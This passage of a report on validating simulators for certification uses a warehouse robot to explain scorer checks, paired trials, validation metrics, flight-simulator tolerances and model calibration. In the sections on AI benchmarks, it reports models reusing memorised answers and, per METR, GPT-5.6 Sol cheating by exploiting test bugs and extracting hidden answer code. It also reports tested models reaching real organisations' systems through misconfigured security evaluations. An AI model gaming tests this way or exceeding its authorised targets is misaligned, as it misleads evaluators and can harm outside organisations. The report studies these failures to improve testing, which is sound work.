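Repeatability also depends on keeping everything else the same. The company should store the exact version of the simulator, the scenarios, the scoring program and the libraries they use, and print those versions on the certificate. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the documentation of a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, shows the level of detail needed. It lists the version of each mathematics library available to the model, the limit on how much text the model can read and write, and the 30-second limit for running a piece of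 code. A slower computer could exceed that time limit and turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If any of these items changes, some of the earlier validation may no longer hold.

### The scorer is part of the instrument

The scoring program should be checked as carefully as the physics. Suppose the simulated robot succeeds in 8,900 of its 10,000 picks, and the scorer wrongly passes 200 of the 1,100 failures. The report then lists 9,100 successes, so a robot below the threshold appears to be above it, even though the scorer judged 98% of the picks correctly. An engineer who watched only the picks scored as failures would never find this fault. If the engineer instead watched recordings of 100 randomly chosen "successes", the chance of finding at least one dropped parcel would be about 89%.

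Audits of AI benchmarks show that scoring faults can be common, though the measured rate depends on which items the auditors examine. SWE-bench Verified is a proxy test for software engineering, with 500 problems drawn from bug reports and feature requests in open-source projects. A model receives the report and the old code and writes a change, which hidden tests check. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, in which software engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required an implementation detail that the description didn't. For example, one set of tests loads a function called `get_annotation` and rejects a correct fix that uses a different name.

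The human programmer's original fix passes these tests, so running that fix through the scorer would not expose the fault. The auditor needs a second correct solution, written by someone who has seen only the description.

OpenAI picked the 138 problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Unfair tests are one reason a model fails, so the sample was bound to contain many of them. The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, because the audit left out the other 362.

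The audit also found evidence that models had seen some of the answers in training. With some prompting, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of certain problems. Such a model can supply the function name that the tests require, so an unfair test can reward memory. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and a model that solved everything except the 82 faulty problems would score about 84%, so there was little room left for improvement that reflected skill alone.

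OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and only those received a closer review. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range excludes tasks whose tests are too lenient, so its upper end roughly agrees with OpenAI's estimate.

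Some of the broken tasks inflate scores. OpenAI reports that the pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 200 of the 731 tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 72.6%, so at least 7.7 points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. On some of these, the tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Models can also find the answer inside the test environment. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

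In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review of the whole benchmark had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review would follow. The June update corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total.

| Benchmark | Problems reviewed closely | Faulty share of those | Faulty share of the whole set |
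| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, which o3 often failed | 59% | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 286 of 731, which a filter flagged | 70–87% | 27–34% |
| FrontierMath | The whole set | 42% | 42% |

Known faults make up a larger share of the whole set in SWE-bench Pro than in the other coding test, even though its headline figure is lower (30% against 59%). The comparison is still rough, because OpenAI selected the problems for review differently in each test.

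The FrontierMath corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch's announcements. As with the grippers, such errors matter less when choosing between two models than when certifying one against a fixed threshold.

### The software around the model

A language model takes a test through software called a harness, which passes the model its instructions, carries out its actions and controls how much of the earlier work it can still see. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports the model's scores under two harnesses. Its best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored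 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning and compressing long conversations.

The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort setting. With OpenAI's features on and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect from the same two features for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

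ARC Prize considers both scores legitimate. The standard harness tests every developer's model under the same conditions, and the other shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. The two kinds of score should not be compared with each other, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% from its developer's harness with Sol's 7.8% from the standard one. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score. A buyer who wants a certificate should ask for the score under the harness that the product will use, because that harness is part of the system being tested.

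### Deciding what counts as success

Changing the scoring rule can change a result even when the runs stay the same. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. On many tasks the model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

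| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR instead judged the model's abilities from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

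The cautious choice depends on the purpose of the certificate. A buyer who wants software written as instructed should count cheating as failure, since the work wasn't done. But for a regulator who wants to know whether a model is too capable to release, counting cheating as failure could make the model look weaker than it is, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Testers should write down their rule before they see the results, then report how much the result changes under the alternatives and treat the test as inconclusive if the verdict changes.

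Cheating often exploits a flaw in the test environment, and some flaws have consequences outside the test. In 2026, testers misconfigured several security evaluations, and AI models that should have attacked only practice targets reached the systems of real organisations. The testers had not checked that the environment was as closed as its specification required. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test of whether models stay within their authorised targets, but testers still need to check the environment's boundary even if a model behaves well on that test.

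### Checks to finish before comparing with reality

| Check | Symptom of a fault |
| --- | --- |
| Solve problems with known answers | The result settles on a wrong value, or the error shrinks too slowly |
| Halve the time step on identical runs | The success rate keeps changing; objects jitter or pass through each other |
| Repeat one run 1,000 times, on idle and busy computers | A few runs end differently; a failure won't recur on replay |
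| Record the versions of all software, scenarios and scoring rules | The score changes between dates although the system under test has not changed |
| Score a correct solution written from the description alone, and an incomplete one | The scorer rejects the correct solution or accepts the incomplete one |
| Inspect random samples of passes and failures | Dropped parcels appear among the passes, or sound work among the failures |
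| Search the environment and the training data for answers | The system meets requirements that the task never stated |
| Repeat the test under the harness that the product will use | The score changes by more than the margin above the threshold |
| Rescore the same runs under other reasonable rules | The verdict changes although the runs are the same |
| Try to reach outside systems from within the test environment | An outside address answers |

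## Comparing the simulator with real tests

After these checks, any gap that remains between simulated and real results probably comes from the simulator's settings, its physics or the test conditions. The company measures the gap with a validation experiment, a real test run mainly to find out how accurately a model predicts. As Shaw and colleagues explain, the testers must measure every important input to the simulation. An ordinary acceptance trial might record only that the robot dropped 20 of 200 parcels. The programmers couldn't recreate those picks in the simulator, because nobody noted what the parcels weighed or how they lay in the bin.

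### Designing the experiment

Roy and Oberkampf (2012), in *Validation*, recommend that experimenters and modellers design the experiment together and simulate it beforehand. A trial run in the simulator might show that success depends strongly on a parcel's centre of mass, which the testers had not planned to measure. They also recommend a blind comparison, in which the experimenters give the modellers the inputs but not the outcomes. The modellers should submit their predictions before they see any results, because a programmer who knows that parcel 57 fell can easily find a reason to lower its friction.

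The testers have to record the outcome the certificate promises, here a successful pick, and score it by the same rule in the simulator and in the real tests. Roy and Oberkampf advise measuring more local quantities as well. For the robot, these could be the grip force, how far a parcel slips and how far from its target it lands. Even if the wrong friction value and the rigid bags offset each other in the success rate, they are unlikely to do so in all of these measurements.

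Paired trials give the most detailed comparison. A camera records how the parcels lie in the bin, and the robot makes one real pick. The programmers then recreate the bin in the simulator and run the same control software. This shows the company which picks turned out differently, as well as any difference between the two success rates.

However, real picks never repeat exactly, because the camera can't record everything that affects them. The testers should therefore put the parcels back in the same positions and repeat some of the real picks to see how often the result changes. If the robot gets the same result only 95% of the time, even an excellent simulator will disagree with a few real picks, and the programmers shouldn't try to explain every disagreement.

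Some engineers are less strict than DoD about keeping validation data separate from calibration data. *Rotorcraft Flight Simulation to Support Aircraft Certification*, by Rylko, van't Hoff and colleagues, describes how helicopter makers could replace some flight tests with simulation. It allows tuning during validation if every setting stays within physically meaningful bounds and the match with component tests does not get worse. The company can tune its simulator and still follow DoD's rule if it sets some picks aside for validation at the start. For example, it can tune on 100 picks and validate on 200 others, but if it then tunes again on the 200, it needs a third set for validation.

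### Choosing the conditions

Suppose the warehouse handles eight kinds of goods, at three fill levels and under three kinds of lighting. That makes 72 combinations, so 200 real picks would give fewer than three for each. The company has to choose which conditions to test most.

Shaw and colleagues review several ways of making this choice. The nuclear power industry developed a procedure in which experts list the physical phenomena that could affect a result and rank them by importance. The experts may share a bias, or overlook a phenomenon that none of them has encountered. Sensitivity analysis instead calculates how much of the uncertainty in the output comes from each uncertain input. But the calculation runs on the simulator, so it can't measure the importance of something the programmers left out, such as the softness of a bag.

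Other engineers measure coverage, which is how much of the intended range of conditions the tests have sampled. They generally prefer spread-out tests to clustered ones. Shaw and colleagues doubt this rule where a system's behaviour changes abruptly. If the gripper holds almost everything below 2 kg and drops almost everything above 2.2 kg, the company learns more from picks clustered near 2 kg than from picks spread evenly between 0.1 and 5 kg.

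A simulator's validation domain is the range of conditions in which someone has compared it with reality. A comparison on half-full bins in good light provides little direct evidence about overflowing bins at night, however many picks it includes.

The company must not use the simulated results to choose which picks to try in the warehouse. Engineers are tempted to retest only the simulated failures, because those look like the interesting cases, but then they will never find a pick that succeeds in the simulator and fails in the warehouse.

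### Two hundred paired picks

Suppose the company draws 200 picks at random from the conditions in the buyer's criterion and runs each one in both places.

| | Real success | Real failure | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated success | 174 | 10 | 184 |
| Simulated failure | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The results agree in 174 + 10 = 184 picks, or 92%. (The simulated robot also succeeds in 184 picks, by coincidence.) This is less impressive than it sounds, because most picks succeed. A program that always printed "success" would agree with the real robot on 90% of picks and miss every failure. The company's simulator does better, but it still misses 10 of the 20 real failures.

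A false pass is a case that the system passes in simulation and fails in reality. A false alarm is the reverse. The rate of each depends on what the engineer divides by.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What share of real failures did the simulator pass? | 10 / 20 | 50% |
| What share of simulated successes failed in reality? | 10 / 184 | 5.4% |
| What share of real successes did the simulator fail? | 6 / 180 | 3.3% |
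| What share of simulated failures succeeded in reality? | 6 / 16 | 37.5% |

A seller could truthfully report a "false-pass rate" of either 5.4% or 50% from this experiment, so a buyer should ask for the whole table.

The correlation summarises how well the simulator predicts individual picks. For two yes-or-no results, the engineer multiplies the two kinds of agreement, subtracts the product of the two kinds of disagreement, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals:

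(174 × 10 − 6 × 10) / √(184 × 16 × 180 × 20) = 1,680 / 3,256 ≈ 0.52

A simulator would score about 0 if its results were unrelated to the real picks and 1 if it predicted every pick correctly.

Because the buyer asked for an average success rate of at least 90%, the relevant figure is the difference between the simulated and real success rates, 92% − 90%, or (10 − 6) / 200. False alarms and false passes offset each other in an average. The simulator overstates success by two percentage points in these trials. Subtracting two points from the simulated score of 91% gives 89%, which is below the required 90%, so this comparison doesn't support the certificate.

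The two-point difference doesn't refute the certificate either, because its standard error is also about two points. The 95% confidence interval runs from an understatement of 1.9 points to an overstatement of 5.9. Pairing barely reduces the standard error, which would have been 2.1 points if the company had compared the 200 real picks with the 10,000 unpaired simulated ones. Statisticians can use the correlation between paired results to get a more precise estimate from the same trials, but not by simple subtraction.

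For other promises, the 50% matters most. The company might use the simulator to decide which parcels to send to a human worker, or to search for dangerous situations before release. In these uses, an unexpected success with one parcel doesn't make up for unexpectedly dropping a vase. In automated driving, a false pass could put a dangerous manoeuvre on the road, whereas a false alarm may take up an engineer's afternoon. A safety certificate based on simulated searches for failures should therefore state the share of real failures that the simulator misses.

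With only 20 real failures, the company can estimate this share only very roughly. The 95% interval around 50% runs from about 27% to 73%. The company could learn more by testing extra picks of the most difficult goods, but it would then have to give those picks less weight when calculating the overall success rate.

A change in the mix of goods can also stop the errors from offsetting each other. Suppose 40 of the 200 picks involved soft bags, and these produced eight false passes and no false alarms. The 160 boxes produced the other two false passes and all six false alarms. The simulator then overstates success by 20 points for bags and understates it by 2.5 points for boxes. With bags making up a fifth of the picks, it overstates overall success by two points. If bags make up half the picks before a holiday, the overstatement grows to almost nine points, even though the simulator and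 the robot are unchanged. The company should publish the comparison separately for each important group of goods, even if the group is small.

### The area between two distributions

A success rate discards most of what the testers measured. If the limit is 10 mm, a parcel that lands 1 mm from its target and one that lands 9 mm away both count as successes. To use these measurements, the company needs to compare their whole distribution in the simulator with that in real tests.

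Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg, in *Validation of imprecise probability models*, use the area validation metric. It starts from the cumulative distribution, a curve that gives, for each value x, the share of results at or below x. If F is the simulator's curve and S is the curve from the real measurements, the metric is the area between them:

d = ∫ |F(x) − S(x)| dx

Suppose three real picks have placement errors of 4, 6 and 8 mm, and the simulator predicts 3, 5 and 7 mm. Between 3 and 4 mm, the simulated curve is at one third and the real curve is at zero. The curves also differ by one third between 5 and 6 mm and between 7 and 8 mm, and they coincide everywhere else. The area between them is three strips, each 1 mm wide and one third high, for a total of 1 mm.

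A second simulator might predict errors of 6, 6 and 6 mm. Its average matches the real average of 6 mm, but the real curve is ⅓ above the simulated curve between 4 and 6 mm, and ⅓ below it between 6 and 8 mm. The area between the curves is 2 × ⅓ + 2 × ⅓, or 1.33 mm. By this measure, the second simulator is worse than the first, because it reproduces none of the variation between picks.

Engineers can interpret the result easily because it has the same unit as the measurement. The analyst has no choices to make in applying the formula, so two people with the same data will get the same answer. Ferson and colleagues note that the formula works even with a single real measurement.

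When every pick has its own predicted distribution, the analyst converts each real measurement into its percentile in that prediction. If the simulator predicts well, the percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100. If most real placement errors fall above the 80th percentile of their predictions, the simulator is too optimistic about accuracy. Using percentiles lets the company pool picks of very different parcels. The area between the predicted and real distributions is then no longer in millimetres unless the analyst converts it back.

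The metric has several weaknesses as a basis for certificates:

- It ignores which result belongs to which pick. If the simulator predicts 8, 6 and 4 mm for picks whose real errors were 4, 6 and 8 mm, the area is zero, although the correlation is −1. Ferson and colleagues give the example of a weather model that predicts summer temperatures in winter and the reverse, and so gets the year's distribution exactly right.
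- It has no sign. Predictions of 5, 7 and 9 mm would also give an area of 1 mm, yet they err on the safe side.
- It gives little weight to rare, large errors. If one real parcel in a hundred lands 50 mm further away than the simulator predicts, the area grows by only 0.5 mm. Ferson and colleagues count low sensitivity to minor differences in the extremes as an advantage, but a buyer may care mainly about the parcel that landed on the floor.
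- It is rarely zero when data are few. If real errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 mm, a perfect simulator would show an average area of about 1.4 mm against three measurements. With a hundred measurements, the average would fall to about a quarter of a millimetre.

By that standard, neither 1 mm nor 1.33 mm is evidence against a simulator after only three picks. The example shows how to calculate the metric, but a company would need far more picks to choose between the two simulators with it.

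When each result is either a success or a failure, the area equals the difference between the two success rates. For the 200 paired picks it is 0.02, the same two-point difference as before, which does not show the 16 disagreements. A report should therefore include the paired table along with the metric.

### Tests that a poor simulator can pass

Many analysts use a significance test to compare a simulator with reality. They assume that the success rates in simulation and in reality are equal, and reject the simulator only if the observed difference would be very unlikely under that assumption. A simulator can pass such a test merely because the company collected little data.

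Suppose the company makes 20 real picks and 16 succeed, a rate of 80% against 91% in the simulator. If the real robot's true rate were 91%, it would have 16 or fewer successes in about 10% of such trials. The usual threshold for rejection is 5%, so the simulator passes despite the 11-point gap. With 200 picks and the same 80%, it would fail decisively. A company that wants its simulator to pass therefore has a reason to make fewer real picks. With more than about 300,000 real picks, the test would reject the simulator for a difference of a tenth of a point, which no buyer would care about.

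The 200 paired picks also show no statistically significant difference between false passes and false alarms. If the two were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as ten to six would occur about 45% of the time. This result is not evidence that the simulator is accurate, because the data are also compatible with an overstatement of more than five percentage points.

The remedy is to state a tolerance and make the company show that the error lies within it. The National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction* defines validation in terms of a tolerance set by the intended use. An analyst can calculate a confidence interval for the difference between model and measurement, or test whether the difference exceeds the tolerance. The test should start from the presumption that the simulator is outside the tolerance. With a tolerance of three points, the 200 picks would not be enough,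 because the one-sided 95% upper bound on the overstatement is 5.3 points. The company would need about 2,150 pairs if the proportions in the table stayed the same. Under this rule, collecting more data makes a good simulator more likely to pass and a bad one less likely.

The company has to set the tolerance, and should fix the method of analysis, before it sees any results. In *Thermal challenge problem*, Hills, Dowding and Swiler compared several teams' answers to a shared exercise in validating a heat model. The teams differed in how they represented uncertainty, which validation metric they used and whether they used the measurements to improve the model. All predicted that the device would fail the regulatory requirement, but their estimates of the failure probability varied by a factor of ten. A company that tried every method in private could report only the one that gave the most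 favorable result. The company's plan should therefore state the metric, the tolerance, the number of pairs and the permitted reasons for discarding a trial, such as a broken camera.

### Errors in the measurements

The real results contain errors too. If a worker wrongly scored four real successes as failures, and the simulator had passed all four, those mistakes would account for the whole two-point gap. A second person who doesn't know the first score or the simulated result should therefore rescore some of the recordings.

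For measured quantities, Rylko and colleagues describe a way to separate the error in the model's assumptions from other errors. An analyst estimates the likely sizes of the numerical, input and measurement errors and, if these are independent, combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

In the three-pick example, the first simulator predicted an average placement error of 5 mm and the testers measured 6 mm, so the difference was 1 mm. Suppose the camera contributes 0.5 mm of uncertainty, the parcels' starting positions 1 mm and the time step 0.2 mm. The combined uncertainty is √(0.25 + 1 + 0.04), or about 1.1 mm. The difference is smaller than this, so the company can't tell whether the physics is wrong. If the difference had been 3 mm, the model's own error would probably lie between 1.9 and 4.1 mm, and the programmers would have good reason to improve the physics.

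A cruder camera increases the uncertainty, so a larger difference becomes acceptable, a loophole similar to the one in significance tests. Rylko and colleagues use a second measure that helps to close it, the confidence ratio, which is the margin between the prediction and the requirement divided by the uncertainty. If parcels must land within 10 mm and the simulator predicts 7 mm, the margin is 3 mm and the ratio is about 2.6. With a camera that is uncertain by 3 mm, the ratio would drop below 1 because the uncertainty would be larger than the margin.

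They propose minimum ratios from 1.0 to 1.4, which they describe as purely notional, with higher values where more depends on the simulation or where it goes further beyond the validation domain. The certificate for picking would not meet even the lowest of these. Its ratio is about a quarter, because its margin is one point and sampling alone leaves an uncertainty of nearly four points in the gap.

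### Ranking and predicting are different skills

Developers often validate a simulator by checking whether it ranks several systems correctly. As noted earlier, an error that is the same for every gripper doesn't change their ranking. An error that varies between grippers can also leave the ranking unchanged, as with simulator A in this invented comparison.

| Gripper | Real success rate | Simulator A | Simulator B |
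| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 86% | 93% | 88% |
| Y | 88% | 94% | 87% |
| Z | 92% | 96% | 92% |

Simulator A ranks the grippers correctly, and the correlation between its scores and the real ones is exactly 1. But it overstates every score by four to seven points, so all three grippers appear to exceed 90% and two of them are false passes. Simulator B puts X and Y in the wrong order, and its correlation is only 0.87. But its errors are at most two points, and it correctly passes only Z.

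Correlation doesn't reveal A's fault because it measures only how closely the scores follow a straight line, not whether that line is too high or too flat. A's line is too flat, so a two-point difference between grippers in real trials becomes a one-point difference in the simulator. If the company knew this relationship would hold for the next gripper, it could convert A's scores into good predictions. It would have to learn the relationship from real trials of several grippers and then check it on a different one.

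The correlation in this table also differs in kind from the 0.52 for the paired picks, because it describes the average scores of several grippers rather than individual picks by one robot. A simulator can predict single picks poorly and still rank grippers well, because errors on individual picks tend to average out. When researchers report a correlation between a robot simulator and reality, readers have to check which kind they mean.

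Ranking also gets harder as systems become more alike. If two grippers have true success rates of around 90% that differ by two percentage points, it takes thousands of real picks to show reliably which is better. Testing a mix of excellent and terrible grippers will produce a high correlation between simulated and real results, but the company usually has to choose between the good ones.

### Flight simulators

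Aviation regulators have the most developed system of fixed tolerances for simulators. US rules long allowed airlines to use simulators to supplement pilots' training in the aircraft but not to replace it completely. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006) describes how the agency allowed wider use in 1980 as simulators improved. Today a simulator's operator must run a long list of tests and compare the results with reference data, preferably from flights of the real aircraft.

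The FAA's *14CFR60 Searchable Version*, the text of the current Part 60 rules, sets a tolerance for each test. In a normal take-off, the simulator has to match the aircraft to within 3 knots of airspeed, 1.5 degrees of pitch and 6 metres of height. The comparison runs from brake release to a height of at least 61 metres, so a simulator can't pass by matching only the end point. In a normal climb, the climb rate has to match to within 0.5 metres per second or 5%, whichever is looser. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) *Easy Access Rules for Aeroplane Flight Simulation Training Devices* (2020) sets the same tolerances for both tests. EASA's *Certification Specifications for Flight Simulation Training Devices (CS-FSTD)* (2026) is a draft of new rules, published for information only.

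People who evaluate AI systems could copy several of these rules without copying the numbers.

| Rule for flight simulators | Possible counterpart for an AI evaluation |
| --- | --- |
| The regulator publishes the tests and tolerances in advance | The buyer or regulator fixes the allowed gap between simulated and real results before the trials |
| Nobody may build a simulator that is correct only at the test points | An outside tester draws new paired conditions that the developer has not seen |
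| Operators must test the whole device as well as its parts | Testers run camera, software, arm and gripper together |
| After moving the device, the operator repeats at least a third of the tests | The company repeats a third of the paired trials after moving to new computers or a new harness |
| The operator reruns all the tests every year, in at least four quarterly blocks | The company runs some paired trials each quarter, not all of them just before an audit |

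The two rules about moving and rerunning come from EASA, which also explains why operators must test the whole device. The tests had become increasingly fragmented, and in 1993 a working group wrote into the international manual that testing each subsystem separately was not acceptable. Developers of AI systems are similarly tempted to test parts separately, because a camera model or a simulated user is much easier to check than the complete system.

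Where regulators don't require a numerical match, as for some simpler devices, EASA asks for the "correct trend and magnitude", and an inspector judges whether the device behaves in a representative way. EASA strongly recommends recording the first results automatically, so that later inspectors compare the device with that record instead of relying on their own opinions. Evaluators could do the same for qualities that are hard to quantify, such as whether a simulated customer gets impatient in a believable way.

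The FAA also has a rule for comparing one simulator with another. When no flight data exist and the manufacturer supplies reference data from its own engineering simulator, the tolerance generally shrinks to 40% of the normal one, so 3 knots becomes 1.2 knots. The tolerance is tighter because two programs that use the same models should agree more closely than a program and an aircraft. The manufacturer must also have validated the original version of its engineering simulator with flight tests. An AI company that checks a new simulator only against its older one could adopt both conditions. Otherwise, small errors could accumulate from one generation to the next even if every comparison passed.

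Training for a new aircraft often begins before the final flight data exist, so the FAA can grant a simulator interim qualification based on preliminary data. The manufacturer should normally supply the final data within 12 months of the aircraft's entry into service, and the operator then has to update the simulator. A certificate for an AI system could likewise expire unless the developer supplied results from real tests by a fixed date.

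Regulators also had to extend the range of conditions over which simulators are validated. FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016) introduced new standards for full stalls, recovery from upsets, icing, gusting crosswinds and bounced landings. A close match in normal take-offs is weak evidence about a stall, because air flows over the wing very differently in a stall. For upset training, operators now have to state which data define the simulator's valid range and confirm that the exercises stay within it, or that the simulation remains trustworthy where they don't. Few AI evaluations define their limits this precisely, although even a short list of the tested conditions would help a buyer.

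Flight-simulator rules are only a partial model for AI certificates, because they are meant to qualify a device for training pilots. A tolerance of 3 knots limits the simulator's error in airspeed but does not limit how often a pilot who trained in it will make mistakes in the air, which examiners assess separately. When a simulated success rate is itself the evidence for a certificate, the tolerance has to be based on how far that rate exceeds the required rate.

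The aircraft also changes much less than most AI systems do. When an airline orders a different engine, the FAA expects new comparisons with flight data only for selected tests that engineers expect the engine to affect significantly. The other tests can use the existing data. An AI developer could try the same after a software update, but nobody can say with much confidence which behaviours have stayed the same after a neural network is retrained. The developer would first need to run a random sample of new paired trials to find out where the old comparison still holds.

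## Estimating what the simulator gets wrong

The 200 paired picks showed the company how far off its simulator was for those picks. The certificate covers picks that nobody has tried, so the company has to estimate the error for those as well. It also wants to know how much of the error comes from wrong settings, which the programmers can correct, and how much comes from wrong physics, which changing the settings won't fix. Statisticians usually start from the method Kennedy and O'Hagan introduced in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001).

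### Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation

The method splits every real measurement into three parts:

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

- z is the measurement, for example how far a parcel slips in the gripper. The conditions of the test, such as the parcel's weight, are x.
- η(x, θ) is the simulator's result under those conditions, with its uncertain settings θ, such as friction, at their best values.
- δ(x) is the discrepancy that remains even at the best settings.
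- ε is the measurement error.

Suppose a 1 kg parcel slips 6 mm and the camera reads 6.5 mm. With the best friction value, the simulator predicts 4 mm. The equation is then 6.5 = 4 + 2 + 0.5, where 2 mm is the simulator's error and 0.5 mm is the camera's. The company knows only the camera reading and the simulator's prediction for whatever friction value someone enters.

O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, separates physical parameters from tuning parameters, and the "best" value means something different for each. Friction is a physical parameter, so its best value is the true one, which somebody could measure on a test bench. A simulator may also have a tuning parameter, such as an artificial stiffness that stops objects from sinking into each other. Its best value is the one that makes the simulator match reality most closely.

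Repeated tests help to estimate the measurement error. If the testers measure the same parcel ten times in the same position, the simulator's prediction and the discrepancy stay the same, so any scatter comes from the measurements. mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, part of a statistics package's documentation, gives a spot-welding example with ten repeats under each of 12 sets of conditions, which is enough to estimate both the measurement error and the typical size of the discrepancy fairly precisely. Another example has only 11 observations in all, so the estimates are likely to be imprecise unless the analyst already knows a good deal.

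Kennedy and O'Hagan estimate the discrepancy for untested parcels with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which similar conditions tend to have similar discrepancies. The analyst either chooses the discrepancy's typical size and a rule for how fast the similarity fades as conditions differ more, or estimates both from the data.

Suppose the warehouse engineers know the friction and the camera is exact. Before any test, they expect a discrepancy of around zero, with a standard deviation of 2 mm. They assume the discrepancies for two parcels whose weights differ by d kilograms have a correlation of exp(−0.89d²). They then test one 1 kg parcel and find a discrepancy of 2 mm. The estimated discrepancy for any other weight is 2 mm times its correlation with the discrepancy at 1 kg, and the standard deviation of the estimate is 2 mm times √(1 − correlation²).

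| Parcel | Correlation with the 1 kg parcel | Estimated discrepancy | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 kg | 1 | 2.0 mm | 0 mm |
| 1.5 kg | 0.80 | 1.6 mm | 1.2 mm |
| 2 kg | 0.41 | 0.8 mm | 1.8 mm |
| 5 kg | 0.00 | 0.0 mm | 2.0 mm |

The test provided no information about heavy parcels, so the estimate of zero and the standard deviation of 2 mm in the last row are what the engineers assumed at the start. The zero is therefore not evidence that the simulator is accurate for heavy parcels, and if the 2 mm was a poor guess, the data can't correct it.

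### The simple machine

In practice the company doesn't know the friction either, and has to estimate the settings and the discrepancy together. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) showed how badly this can go with an example that fits on one line. A machine turns effort x into work y. The simulator has no friction, so it predicts y = βx, where β is the rate at which effort becomes work. The real machine loses some work to friction, and loses more as the effort rises:

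y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At very low effort the losses vanish, so the true value of β is 0.65. At an effort of 4, the machine does 2.17 units of work instead of the 2.6 it would do without losses. The curve bends so gently that it takes a lot of data to detect the bend.

O'Hagan first fitted the straight line as most engineers would, assuming that any deviation from it was measurement error. He varied the number of measurements and the range of effort they covered. Each entry is the estimate of β with its standard deviation.

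| Measurements | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

In the middle column, the true value lies about three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and more than six with 91. The estimate hardly moves, so the extra data only make the analyst more confident in a wrong number. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020) describes the same effect in models of the electrical currents in heart cells.

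The predictions are also wrong. With β = 0.571, the simulator predicts 3.43 units of work at an effort of 6, with a standard deviation of only 0.07, but the real machine does 3.00.

Correcting β alone would make the prediction worse. If somebody measured the true value and entered 0.65, the simulator would predict 3.9, because the wrong value had been making up for part of the missing friction. Something similar could happen in the warehouse, where the friction value that was too high offset the effect of the rigid bags. An engineer who carefully measures the film's friction and enters the right value may find that the simulator matches the robot less well, and be tempted to put the old value back.

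The table also suggests two ways to detect wrong physics. A physical constant shouldn't depend on which data the analyst uses, but here the estimate falls from 0.605 to 0.529 as the effort rises. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) lists such incompatible estimates as a common result of ignoring a model's faults. The leftover errors also form a pattern. A line with a slope of 0.565 runs below the real curve at an effort of 1 and above it at 4, whereas measurement error alone would scatter points on both sides of the line at every effort. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the leftover errors vary smoothly with the conditions. If the programmers can see what is missing, in this case friction, they would do better to add it to the simulator.

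### Why the data cannot separate settings from discrepancy

Adding a discrepancy term to the simple machine makes the range of plausible values for β much wider. The range no longer shrinks around the wrong value as data accumulate, but it still excludes the correct value, 0.65.

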